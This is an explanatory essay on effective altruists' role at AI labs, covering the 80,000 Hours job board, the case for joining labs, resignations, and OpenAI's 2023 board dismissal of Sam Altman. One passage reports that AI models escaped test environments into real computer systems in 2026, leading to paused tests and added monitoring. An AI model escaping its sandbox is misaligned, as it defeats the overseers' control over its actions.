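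A recent version of the 80,000 Hours job board listed 26 openings for American policy fellowships, 15 posts in the US government and 14 in the British government, although some of these concerned pandemics or nuclear weapons. The charity recommends working at government AI institutes partly because they find it harder to recruit, as they can't match the labs' salaries. It also warns that a government or an independent testing organisation may distrust an applicant who still owns shares in an AI company.

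People also move from effective altruism into philanthropy connected to the labs. The movement's *Opportunities Board* has advertised a job leading the OpenAI Foundation's grants on the safety of AI models, at $220,000 to $300,000 a year.

### How many safety staff are effective altruists?

The placement figures don't show how many of these people were effective altruists, because neither MATS nor Clay recorded EA affiliation. A fellow whose stipend was partly paid for by Open Philanthropy is EA-linked at most. Counting every MATS alumnus as an effective altruist will give a much higher number than asking alumni whether they describe themselves that way, and neither method would measure the same thing as a survey of the labs' own staff.

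Clay's data put an upper limit on how many people the nine fellowships could have supplied to the labs' safety teams. If about 80% of the 647 work in AI safety, that is roughly 520 people. Most of them are at non-profits, so fewer than 260 hold all other safety jobs combined, including those in governments, universities, start-ups and the labs. The number on the labs' safety teams must be well below 260, at least among the alumni Clay could trace.

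The evidence identifies a few EA-affiliated safety staff by name, such as Karnofsky and Carlsmith, but sets no useful upper limit on their share of the field. A headcount would help establish the total number of safety staff. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes an attempt to make one for MATS in spring 2026, almost entirely from public information, but employers' public staff pages seldom mention whether someone is affiliated with effective altruism.

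The labs also have other sources of recruits. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described how Anthropic was attracting top engineers from both rivals. These engineers need no fellowship or careers charity to change jobs, and may have no tie to effective altruism. It is therefore risky to assume that people came to Anthropic through the movement merely because its founders had ties to it.

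### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice on lab jobs

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* concluded in June 2023 that "many roles" at the labs could do a lot to reduce risks from AI. It listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage. As late as February 2024, an 80,000 Hours staff member wrote that even a job outside safety could be the best career step for some readers, and that this was the main reason the organization's job board listed such jobs.

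Several senior safety researchers resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024. Their team had reportedly not received the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised. It also emerged that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing staff's equity unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. In response, 80,000 Hours stopped listing OpenAI jobs that were only loosely connected to safety and kept those in information security and direct safety work.

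Some effective altruists wanted the charity 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI altogether. In July 2024, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the company had been too manipulative and reckless to be listed. The job board's manager replied that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer, and that even a reckless company should have good security staff, because it would be worse if somebody stole its models.

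The manager's argument works better for security than for alignment research. The theft of a dangerous model does harm whatever the company's motives, but the value of an "alignment" job depends on what the company means by it. Critics pointed out that 80,000 Hours was relying on OpenAI's own descriptions of its teams just after OpenAI had broken a promise to one of them. One critic added that people who need a job board to tell them about OpenAI are unlikely to do important work there. 80,000 Hours kept the listings but rewrote their disclaimers.

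In August 2024, 80,000 Hours published a substantially revised guide to working at frontier AI companies. 80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler (2024) explained that the events of the previous year had made them more concerned about working for these companies. The guide's wording changed from "many roles" to "some roles". 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), as updated, no longer lists influence over governance as an advantage, and says that the hope of changing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It recommends safety research, some governance work, information security and designing policies such as RSPs. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and building more powerful models, unless readers trust the company's leaders a great deal.

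The guide also warns that companies have steered applicants for safety jobs towards other posts during hiring. It adds that high pay that increases with time can make it hard to leave, and suggests keeping savings, and friends who don't depend on the company's success.

The job board now gives all three labs the same label, "AI safety, policy & security roles only". A recent version listed 39 such openings at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The label again covers policy posts at OpenAI, which the rule announced in mid-2024 had excluded.

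The larger change since then came in July 2026, when the charity's job board stopped listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. By then about 88% of the board's users clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, so the decision partly reflected users' existing interests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), it kept the junior posts in those fields mainly as training. It hopes that people who learn to weigh evidence and expected value at a global health charity will later bring those habits to AI, though it acknowledges that the charities advertising the jobs see the purpose of those jobs differently.

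## The argument for funding or joining an AI company in order to make it safer

80,000 Hours still lists safety jobs at all three labs because it accepts part of an argument that effective altruists have used for years. Open Philanthropy relied on it in 2017 when it granted OpenAI $30 million. According to this argument, people who fear advanced AI should fund, found or join the companies that build it, so as to make them safer. It has four premises:

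1. Somebody will build very capable AI soon, whoever abstains.
2. People who work at the frontier shape how companies build it.
3. Careful people who go there stay careful.
4. The gain in safety is larger than the harm from speeding AI up.

The conclusion follows only if all of these assumptions hold. An influential engineer does little good if owning shares makes them careless, and a careful company can still do harm by making its rivals hurry.

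Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way. He thinks that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. So Anthropic tries to build carefully and still succeed commercially, hoping that other companies will then compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

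Joe Carlsmith defended the argument with far more doubt when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he believes no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not justify the risk. He wrote in an essay that the only viable justifications "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead". He still judged Anthropic good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure than he would have liked. One reader, Greg Colbourn, told him that the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

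### Would somebody else have built it as soon?

Few people doubt that somebody would eventually build very capable AI if effective altruists stayed away. The word "soon" is harder to defend. The media scholar Dave Karpf rejects any talk of inevitability, because laws change what companies can profit from. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," wrote Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

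Carlsmith could agree with that, since he thinks governments should restrain every developer until people understand much better how to build superintelligence safely. But one company can't impose that restraint by stopping its own work. Some rivals' statements suggest they would continue regardless, so he doesn't expect them to follow its example. The first premise may therefore be true for an engineer deciding where to work, even if it is false for a government deciding what the law should be.

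The race to build large language models is a historical test of this argument. Critics say people with EA ties helped to start the race, citing work that several of Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. Defenders usually reply that others would have done the same work within months.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and several colleagues published a paper on what they called scaling laws. They had found that a language model's errors shrink predictably as its makers add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. For model size, the relation was roughly

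loss ∝ N^(−0.076),

where N is the number of parameters and loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word. With enough data, a model ten times as large has a loss about 16% lower. That sounds modest, but it told any company with money that spending more would reliably buy a better model. Four of Anthropic's seven founders worked on this paper.

Amodei applied this idea to GPT-3. In a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes how he wanted to train the model on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer that Microsoft was supplying, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should go as fast as possible but delay releasing the model, so that it would have time to make it safe before less careful rivals caught up. But OpenAI offered outside developers access to the model about two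 weeks after the GPT-3 paper came out.

Other companies were already building larger models at the time.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

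The size of the largest model grew about elevenfold in the year before GPT-3. At that rate, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size around January 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did, so "within months" looks right if size is the only measure.

However, the trend began with GPT-2, which Amodei's team had also helped to build, and Nvidia's model copied GPT-2's design at a larger size. Companies were also much more willing to pay for a 17-billion-parameter model than to make the huge investments that came later. Hao reports that Google's leaders turned down a plan to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT. Meta's leaders were not interested either. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal. DeepMind moved quickly and had trained a model larger than GPT-3 by the end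 of 2020, but only after GPT-3 had led it to spend more on language models.

Estimates of the total speed-up are guesses. One critic of Anthropic's founders thinks that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. A defender of the 2017 grant, who thought it was quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made, guessed in an online discussion that people with EA or longtermist motives had sped up AI by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI. He added that most people he talked to would give a lower figure. His guess deserves more weight than the critic's because it counts against the grant he was defending.

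It is less clear how much of this speed-up was due to effective altruism. Of the four founders who worked on the scaling paper, only Amodei has well-documented EA ties from that time. Alec Radford, who created the first GPT, and Ilya Sutskever, who had long believed in scaling, have no known EA ties. EA-linked money probably mattered less than EA-linked people did. Amodei was already working at OpenAI when it received the grant, and Anthropic raised its first large sums only after rivals had seen from GPT-3 what scale could do.

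### What people at the frontier can change

Anthropic argued in 2023 that a safety organisation should train large models because some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and because some methods for making AI safe work only on large models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the more general argument that the people building AI can change the odds of disaster. They choose the safeguards against misuse and how carefully to train a model, and they can hold it back if something looks wrong. He is responding to how people sometimes talked when he worked on AI risk in 2016, as if building AI meant rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

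Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons are an example of such a choice, and other companies copied its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders can do some of the same work. METR tests models without building any, but it needs the companies' permission for inside access. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, without waiting for rivals to do the same. A chief executive can make that decision directly, whereas a campaigner outside the company would have to persuade the chief executive or get a law passed.

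Carlsmith names other useful things a lab can do, such as publishing alignment research on the newest models, demonstrating the models' frightening behaviour and telling governments what it has seen. He imagines the industry with and without Anthropic and feels worse about the version without it, but he recognises that this thought experiment is flawed because Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing something else, perhaps at a non-profit, a government institute or a rival lab that needs them more. He worries that Anthropic has already absorbed too much of the field's talent, and admits that he adds to the problem by joining.

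He is also wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic doing something good that would badly hurt its business. That considerably limits the second premise. The evidence supports it for safety measures that a company can take while staying competitive. If safety requires a company to give up its competitive position, influence inside the company may achieve very little.

### Pay, shares and costly choices

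Readers of Carlsmith's essay asked why he would accept shares at all, since he might lose a great deal of money if he concluded that further training was unsafe and said so. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, and that it was worst for a company's leaders, who hold the most shares and have the most influence. He planned to accept his shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security, freedom and family, and to reconsider once he knew the job better.

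Another Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares hardly affected their judgement. They thought their colleagues, their stable, high-status job and the pleasure of knowing what was going on inside the company biased them more. A reader answered that people often fail to notice what sways them. These other influences are not very reassuring in any case, since each also encourages an employee to stay at the company and think well of it.

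The pay also makes it hard to leave. One commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Carlsmith said he would try to live so that he could comfortably afford to quit. He also negotiated the right to publish his views on AI freely, though Anthropic must approve what he writes about his own work there. Anthropic had earlier used secret agreements to stop some departing staff from criticising it, but it has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

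Anthropic has made some choices for safety that cost it money. The clearest example came in 2022, when it had a working version of Claude but used it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, which could have been worth billions of dollars, though its leaders could not have known then how popular a chatbot would be.

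Anthropic's later choices have given up less relative to its size. In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some of their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Safety concerns have never led Anthropic to stop improving its models, and its revised RSP no longer implies that it would stop unilaterally.

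Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself in an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's essay, said he would want to quit the race if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, since it might persuade governments and rivals that the danger was real, or they might laugh and carry on. This reasoning is sensible, but under strong competition it will nearly always favour continuing, because the signs will usually be unclear and rivals will usually seem likely to carry on. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out even if others don't, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

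### What Anthropic told its early backers

A long-running dispute over Anthropic's intentions bears on how far people should trust its leaders. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in its first round, said in a statement that is no longer online that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from a discussion with Amodei in October 2022. He thought Anthropic would train models as good as any in the world and study them privately, but release only second-best models, so that it could stay relevant without pushing its rivals to go faster. A critic of the company has reported that Nishad Singh, one of the FTX executives who invested in 2022, had the same understanding.

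Amodei's public remark in 2022 that Anthropic should not race ahead of other labs was consistent with this, and the company's first two public models were weaker than OpenAI's best. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat its competitors on most common tests. The company has regularly released frontier models since.

When a critic raised this with several Anthropic employees at a social event, some said it had never been an explicit commitment, but something the company had generally been trying to do a couple of years earlier. Carlsmith, writing for himself, gave a fuller defence. He thinks the reluctance was genuine, since Anthropic had made sacrifices for it, but always open to change. He argued that benefiting from sincere reluctance that later gives way is different from breaking a promise. He added that if Anthropic did make such a commitment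 and then broke it, people should expect less of its other safety commitments.

Two or three people with good reason to listen carefully came away believing much the same thing, so Amodei probably said something close to it. Nobody has produced a written promise. Most likely he described his plan at the time, and his listeners took it as a commitment. Even on this charitable reading, Anthropic gained from the misunderstanding. Moskovitz was among its first backers, and effective altruists who worried about a race had one more reason to support it. When the plan changed, the company could have told them plainly, but it seems not to have.

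The change also weakened the case for Anthropic's existence. Releasing the best models gives rivals a much stronger reason to hurry than releasing only second-best ones. Karpf pointed out that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive was warning about, and was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

### People who resigned

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 hoping that it would become more responsible as its models grew more powerful. He resigned in April 2024 and wrote that he had lost confidence that it would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI gave up its claim on such shares after the terms became public, so he did not lose them. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which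 publishes forecasts of how AI might develop.

Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned the following month and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks, so unlike Kokotajlo, he had evidently lost faith in OpenAI but not in working at a frontier lab.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X, he wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight.

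Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

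Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He did expect the race to force compromises, such as skipping steps in overseeing its models. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had worked there for only four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. Leaving before then makes it hard to accuse him of talking up Anthropic's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. His short stay also limits what he can have learned about Anthropic.

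Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what AI researchers believe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He stayed at the company. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Within days, Amodei published his proposal to slow AI development without halting it.

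Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, disputed news reports that described Jacob Coxon as a programmer frightened by his own work. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined a lab, and that an organised EA network had helped him make his exit as dramatic as possible. In 2021, Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in technology and politics, which had reportedly received EA grants. According to the Capital Research Center, he received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Goertzel called the exact figure online gossip, because the records no longer seem to be public.

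If the scholarship is real, Coxon has a financial link to EA, and readers would have understood him better had they known about it. The scholarship would not show that anyone planned the resignation with him. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt, and his evidence for a coordinated campaign is mostly Coxon's background and the timing. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) gave a different account in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, writing that Coxon had no idea what his posts would set off. In Lambert's account, researchers had quit over safety before and attracted much less notice, but a summer of alarming incidents and scientific breakthroughs had made the public readier to listen. This better explains why Coxon's resignation drew so much more attention than earlier ones, which also had sympathetic networks behind them.

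Goertzel's account may weaken the argument for taking part more than the newspapers' version did. He says Coxon was already worried when he joined the labs and meant to change them from within. If so, Coxon stayed careful, as the third premise requires, and after three years decided he could do more good outside. People took his warning seriously because he had worked at the labs, so his jobs did give him some influence, but he had to leave to use it.

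### Is the extra safety worth the lost time?

The fourth premise compares two quantities. Let s be the number of years by which the people or money in question speed AI up. Let h be the number of percentage points that each lost year of preparation adds to the chance of catastrophe, and g the number that their safety work removes. Taking part lowers the risk if

g > s × h.

Suppose that speeding up AI by a year adds two percentage points of risk (an invented figure). If effective altruists at OpenAI sped it up by six months, their safety work would have to remove one point to break even. If they sped it up by three years, their work would have to remove six. Hubinger puts the total remaining risk over the next decade at somewhat more than ten points, so removing six would be hard for a field that doesn't yet have a plan for superintelligence.

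Amodei argues in a recent essay that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Governments also did little about catastrophic AI risk before ChatGPT alarmed them, and they might have started later if ChatGPT had. If this is right, the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 lost less useful time than its critics suppose.

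The same essay implies that h is now large. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He also reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. A month of speed-up that did little harm in 2020 could therefore do a lot in 2026, and Anthropic's safety work would now have to achieve much more to make up for the company's part in the race.

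Most of the disagreement is about this fourth premise. The first premise affects it, because "others would have done it within months" is a claim that s is small. People who stay at the labs and people who leave largely agree about the danger. Carlsmith, Hubinger and Coxon all take the possibility of human extinction seriously and doubt that any company is ready to build superintelligence. They disagree about whether their presence at a lab does more to prevent the catastrophe or to hasten it, and nobody has measured either effect.

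The answer can also vary between jobs at one company. Carlsmith pointed out that a person's own work can do good even at an organisation that does harm overall. Hubinger's research at Anthropic adds mainly to g. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his three years of work added mainly to s, whatever he believed at the time. Investors have less control than either of them, because a company can spend their money on safety research or on a larger model. The argument is therefore weakest when effective altruists use it to justify buying shares, as several did when Anthropic was founded.

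## OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman

Effective altruists gained little control over the labs they invested in by buying shares. They appeared to have much more control at OpenAI, where people from the movement sat on the board and could vote to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, two of these directors helped to dismiss Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and both directors lost their seats.

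### What a director could do

In 2023 a non-profit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company that built and sold OpenAI's models. The non-profit's directors chose the chief executive and could dismiss him. Under the bylaws, a majority of them could also remove another director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat or vote.

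The directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission, which was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about this kind of duty in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to Piedmont Exedra, he told the jury that a non-profit has no owners, that its directors must be faithful to its mission, and that they may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing it. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was fairly conventional.

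An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The lawsuit made public the sworn testimony of most of the people involved in Altman's removal, and that testimony is now the best evidence of why the directors acted.

### The three directors

Three people with posts at EA organisations have sat on the board that dismissed Altman or its predecessors.

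| Director | On the board | EA tie |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | 2017–2021 | Co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy |
| Tasha McCauley | November 2018–November 2023 | Trustee of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Helen Toner | 2021–November 2023 | Former research analyst at Open Philanthropy |

Karnofsky's seat came with Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who had also taught people about AI. Toner had left Open Philanthropy before becoming director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy largely funded. EA-affiliated directors held two seats at a time from late 2018 and never had a majority.

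Little is known about what Karnofsky did with his vote. The testimony covers the period from 2022 in much more detail and mostly describes directors trying to find out what was going on. McCauley said she had joined "cautiously optimistic" about the non-profit structure, which depended on managers keeping the board informed. Toner learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. She testified that she was used to the board not being told things, according to the Daily Journal.

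The directors also spent a good deal of time on conflicts of interest. They agreed that nobody closely involved with a company training its own frontier language models in competition with OpenAI should serve on the board. (Karnofsky had left in the year his wife co-founded such a company.) In April 2023 Altman nevertheless proposed that Adam D'Angelo leave the board because D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold access to several firms' models, though it trained none of its own. Toner testified that Altman and Greg Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively (extract in Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*).

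Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman whom he expected to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him this would be very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. The three directors also learned that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund, although he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in the company. The directors did not need a view about existential risk to take a side in any of these disputes, and D'Angelo, who held no EA post, sided with Toner and McCauley, who had both held one.

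### From nine directors to six

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Hurd then left for separate reasons. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

These departures shrank the board from nine members to six, which reduced the votes needed to dismiss Altman from five to four. Four directors eventually voted against him, which would not have been enough on the larger board. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

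### 17–22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chairman. They told Altman by video call at about noon San Francisco time, and about half an hour later they announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned from the company that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

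By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but then let the deadline for doing so pass. That day or the next, they also talked to Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. The directors instead chose Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new research team to lead.

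On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed it. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he had changed sides because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed".

The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time. Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, and D'Angelo would stay. The new directors would be Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who would serve as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

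### The case for an EA coup

Within days of the removal, Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote an opinion piece for The Information blaming the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for endangering the prospect of free doctors and nearly free tutors for everyone. Khosla had a large financial interest in Altman's return, though two of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were affiliated with EA.

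Before the dismissal, the directors discussed adding an AI safety expert to the board. Heath lists four people they considered, all with ties to Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra worked there, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had advised it, and it had funded Dan Hendrycks's non-profit. Toner testified that Altman was slow to act and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead. These discussions are better evidence than the directors' CVs that either EA-affiliated director was trying to bring the movement's concerns into OpenAI, though a board with OpenAI's mission could want a safety expert for its own reasons.

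In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a study of how governments and companies can show that their promises about AI are sincere. They treated Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as a credible signal, because the company gave up revenue by doing so, and compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with this restraint. Altman complained to Toner that such criticism from a director could hurt OpenAI while regulators were investigating it.

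Sutskever agreed with Altman at the time. He testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and supported it at least once. Soon afterwards, he helped her dismiss Altman. The dispute over the paper gave Toner a personal reason to want Altman out, apart from any belief about AI.

The dispute seems to have hurt Altman mainly because of how he pursued it. McCauley testified that Altman falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously leave the board. When the directors compared accounts, the argument about Toner's loyalty gave them another reason to doubt his honesty.

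OpenAI's lawyer plainly wanted to put on record the question of whether the directors meant to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, the company with the closest EA ties. She asked Sutskever about the connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, to his wife Daniela Amodei, and to her brother Dario. Sutskever's lawyer objected that this was a waste of time. The connections are real, but they are very weak evidence of such a plan. By the time the board removed Altman, Toner had been gone from Open Philanthropy for years, and Karnofsky had not yet joined Anthropic.

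The merger talks are more substantial evidence. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership in the merger, and that both Amodeis joined a call about it and were excited but raised practical obstacles. He was very unhappy with the idea, but recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had initiated contact.

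Toner disputed his account. The Marketing AI Institute quotes her as writing that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen", and that she did not remember the other directors supporting a merger. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), she testified that the board discussed both a merger and Dario Amodei as chief executive, and that she thought a merger was "an option worth considering" among difficult ones.

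There is some reason to doubt Sutskever's memory on this point. When he testified, he still owned OpenAI shares and believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and a story about Toner favouring a rival suited OpenAI. But even by his account, the talks started after the dismissal, when the directors urgently needed somebody to run the company. The talks suggest whom the directors trusted in an emergency, but they are poor evidence of why the board dismissed Altman.

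### The case against it

The same interests make Sutskever's testimony against Altman and himself more credible. Heath reports that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, who was making them valuable. Sutskever had no known tie to effective altruism, and he testified that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he raised his concerns.

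Toner likewise testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious worries about Altman, and that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour that included problems with "honesty and candor" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions go away.

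D'Angelo, who most likely asked Sutskever for the memo, held no EA post. His closest link to the movement was a seat on the board of Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz co-founded, which makes him EA-linked at most, through a personal tie. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, who had no known EA tie. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

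McCauley's testimony is the most useful source on the directors' objections. A lawyer asked her about six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision to remove Altman. Several concerned a safety board, run jointly with Microsoft, that reviewed models before release.

| What McCauley agreed had counted against Altman | Honesty or disclosure? | Safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board | No | Yes |
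| Claiming that the safety board had approved all three of a set of GPT-4 enhancements | Yes | Yes |
| Not disclosing a GPT-4 test in India that had skipped joint safety review | Yes | Yes |
| Not telling directors before ChatGPT's release | Yes | No |
| Misreporting McCauley's opinion of Toner | Yes | No |
| Claiming that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Yes | Yes |

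Five of the six concern honesty or disclosure, which supports the board's stated ground. Four also concern safety. The two issues overlap because much of what the directors believed they had been misled about was safety review. Toner therefore separated them too sharply when she told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety (Fortune, 2023).

A director didn't need to be an effective altruist to object to Altman's alleged conduct, since safety was part of OpenAI's stated mission. Schizer was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without review and falsely told others that none was needed. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. D'Angelo and Sutskever, who had not come through the movement, voted with the two EA-affiliated directors to remove Altman.

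Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to California Insider, and said he regretted what he called misunderstandings. Some of the evidence against him was weak. Sutskever relied on Murati for the story about GPT-4 Turbo and didn't ask the company's lawyer, Jason Kwon, whether it was true. Sutskever also said that, in hindsight, he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. The directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side before voting, and Sutskever blamed the rushed process on their inexperience in board matters. These are good reasons to doubt the directors' judgement, but they are little evidence either way about whether EA beliefs motivated them.

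The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust, that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI also said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the removal. Taylor and Summers had no obvious reason to defend the old board against the charge that it had acted on ideology, so this finding is evidence against the coup theory, though it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had released a written report. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board and Taylor himself had reportedly mentioned their many connections.

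The two EA-affiliated directors were still necessary to Altman's removal. If their seats had been empty, Sutskever and D'Angelo would have faced Altman and Brockman two against two. If people from Altman's list had filled the seats, the board would probably not have removed him. The movement's earlier presence at OpenAI helped put two people on the board who did not depend on Altman for money or position, and their independence mattered in November 2023. This is a more modest influence than Khosla alleged.

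### Why the directors lost

By Monday 20 November, Sutskever had changed sides. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four remaining board votes and could legally have refused to back down, but they gave way the next day.

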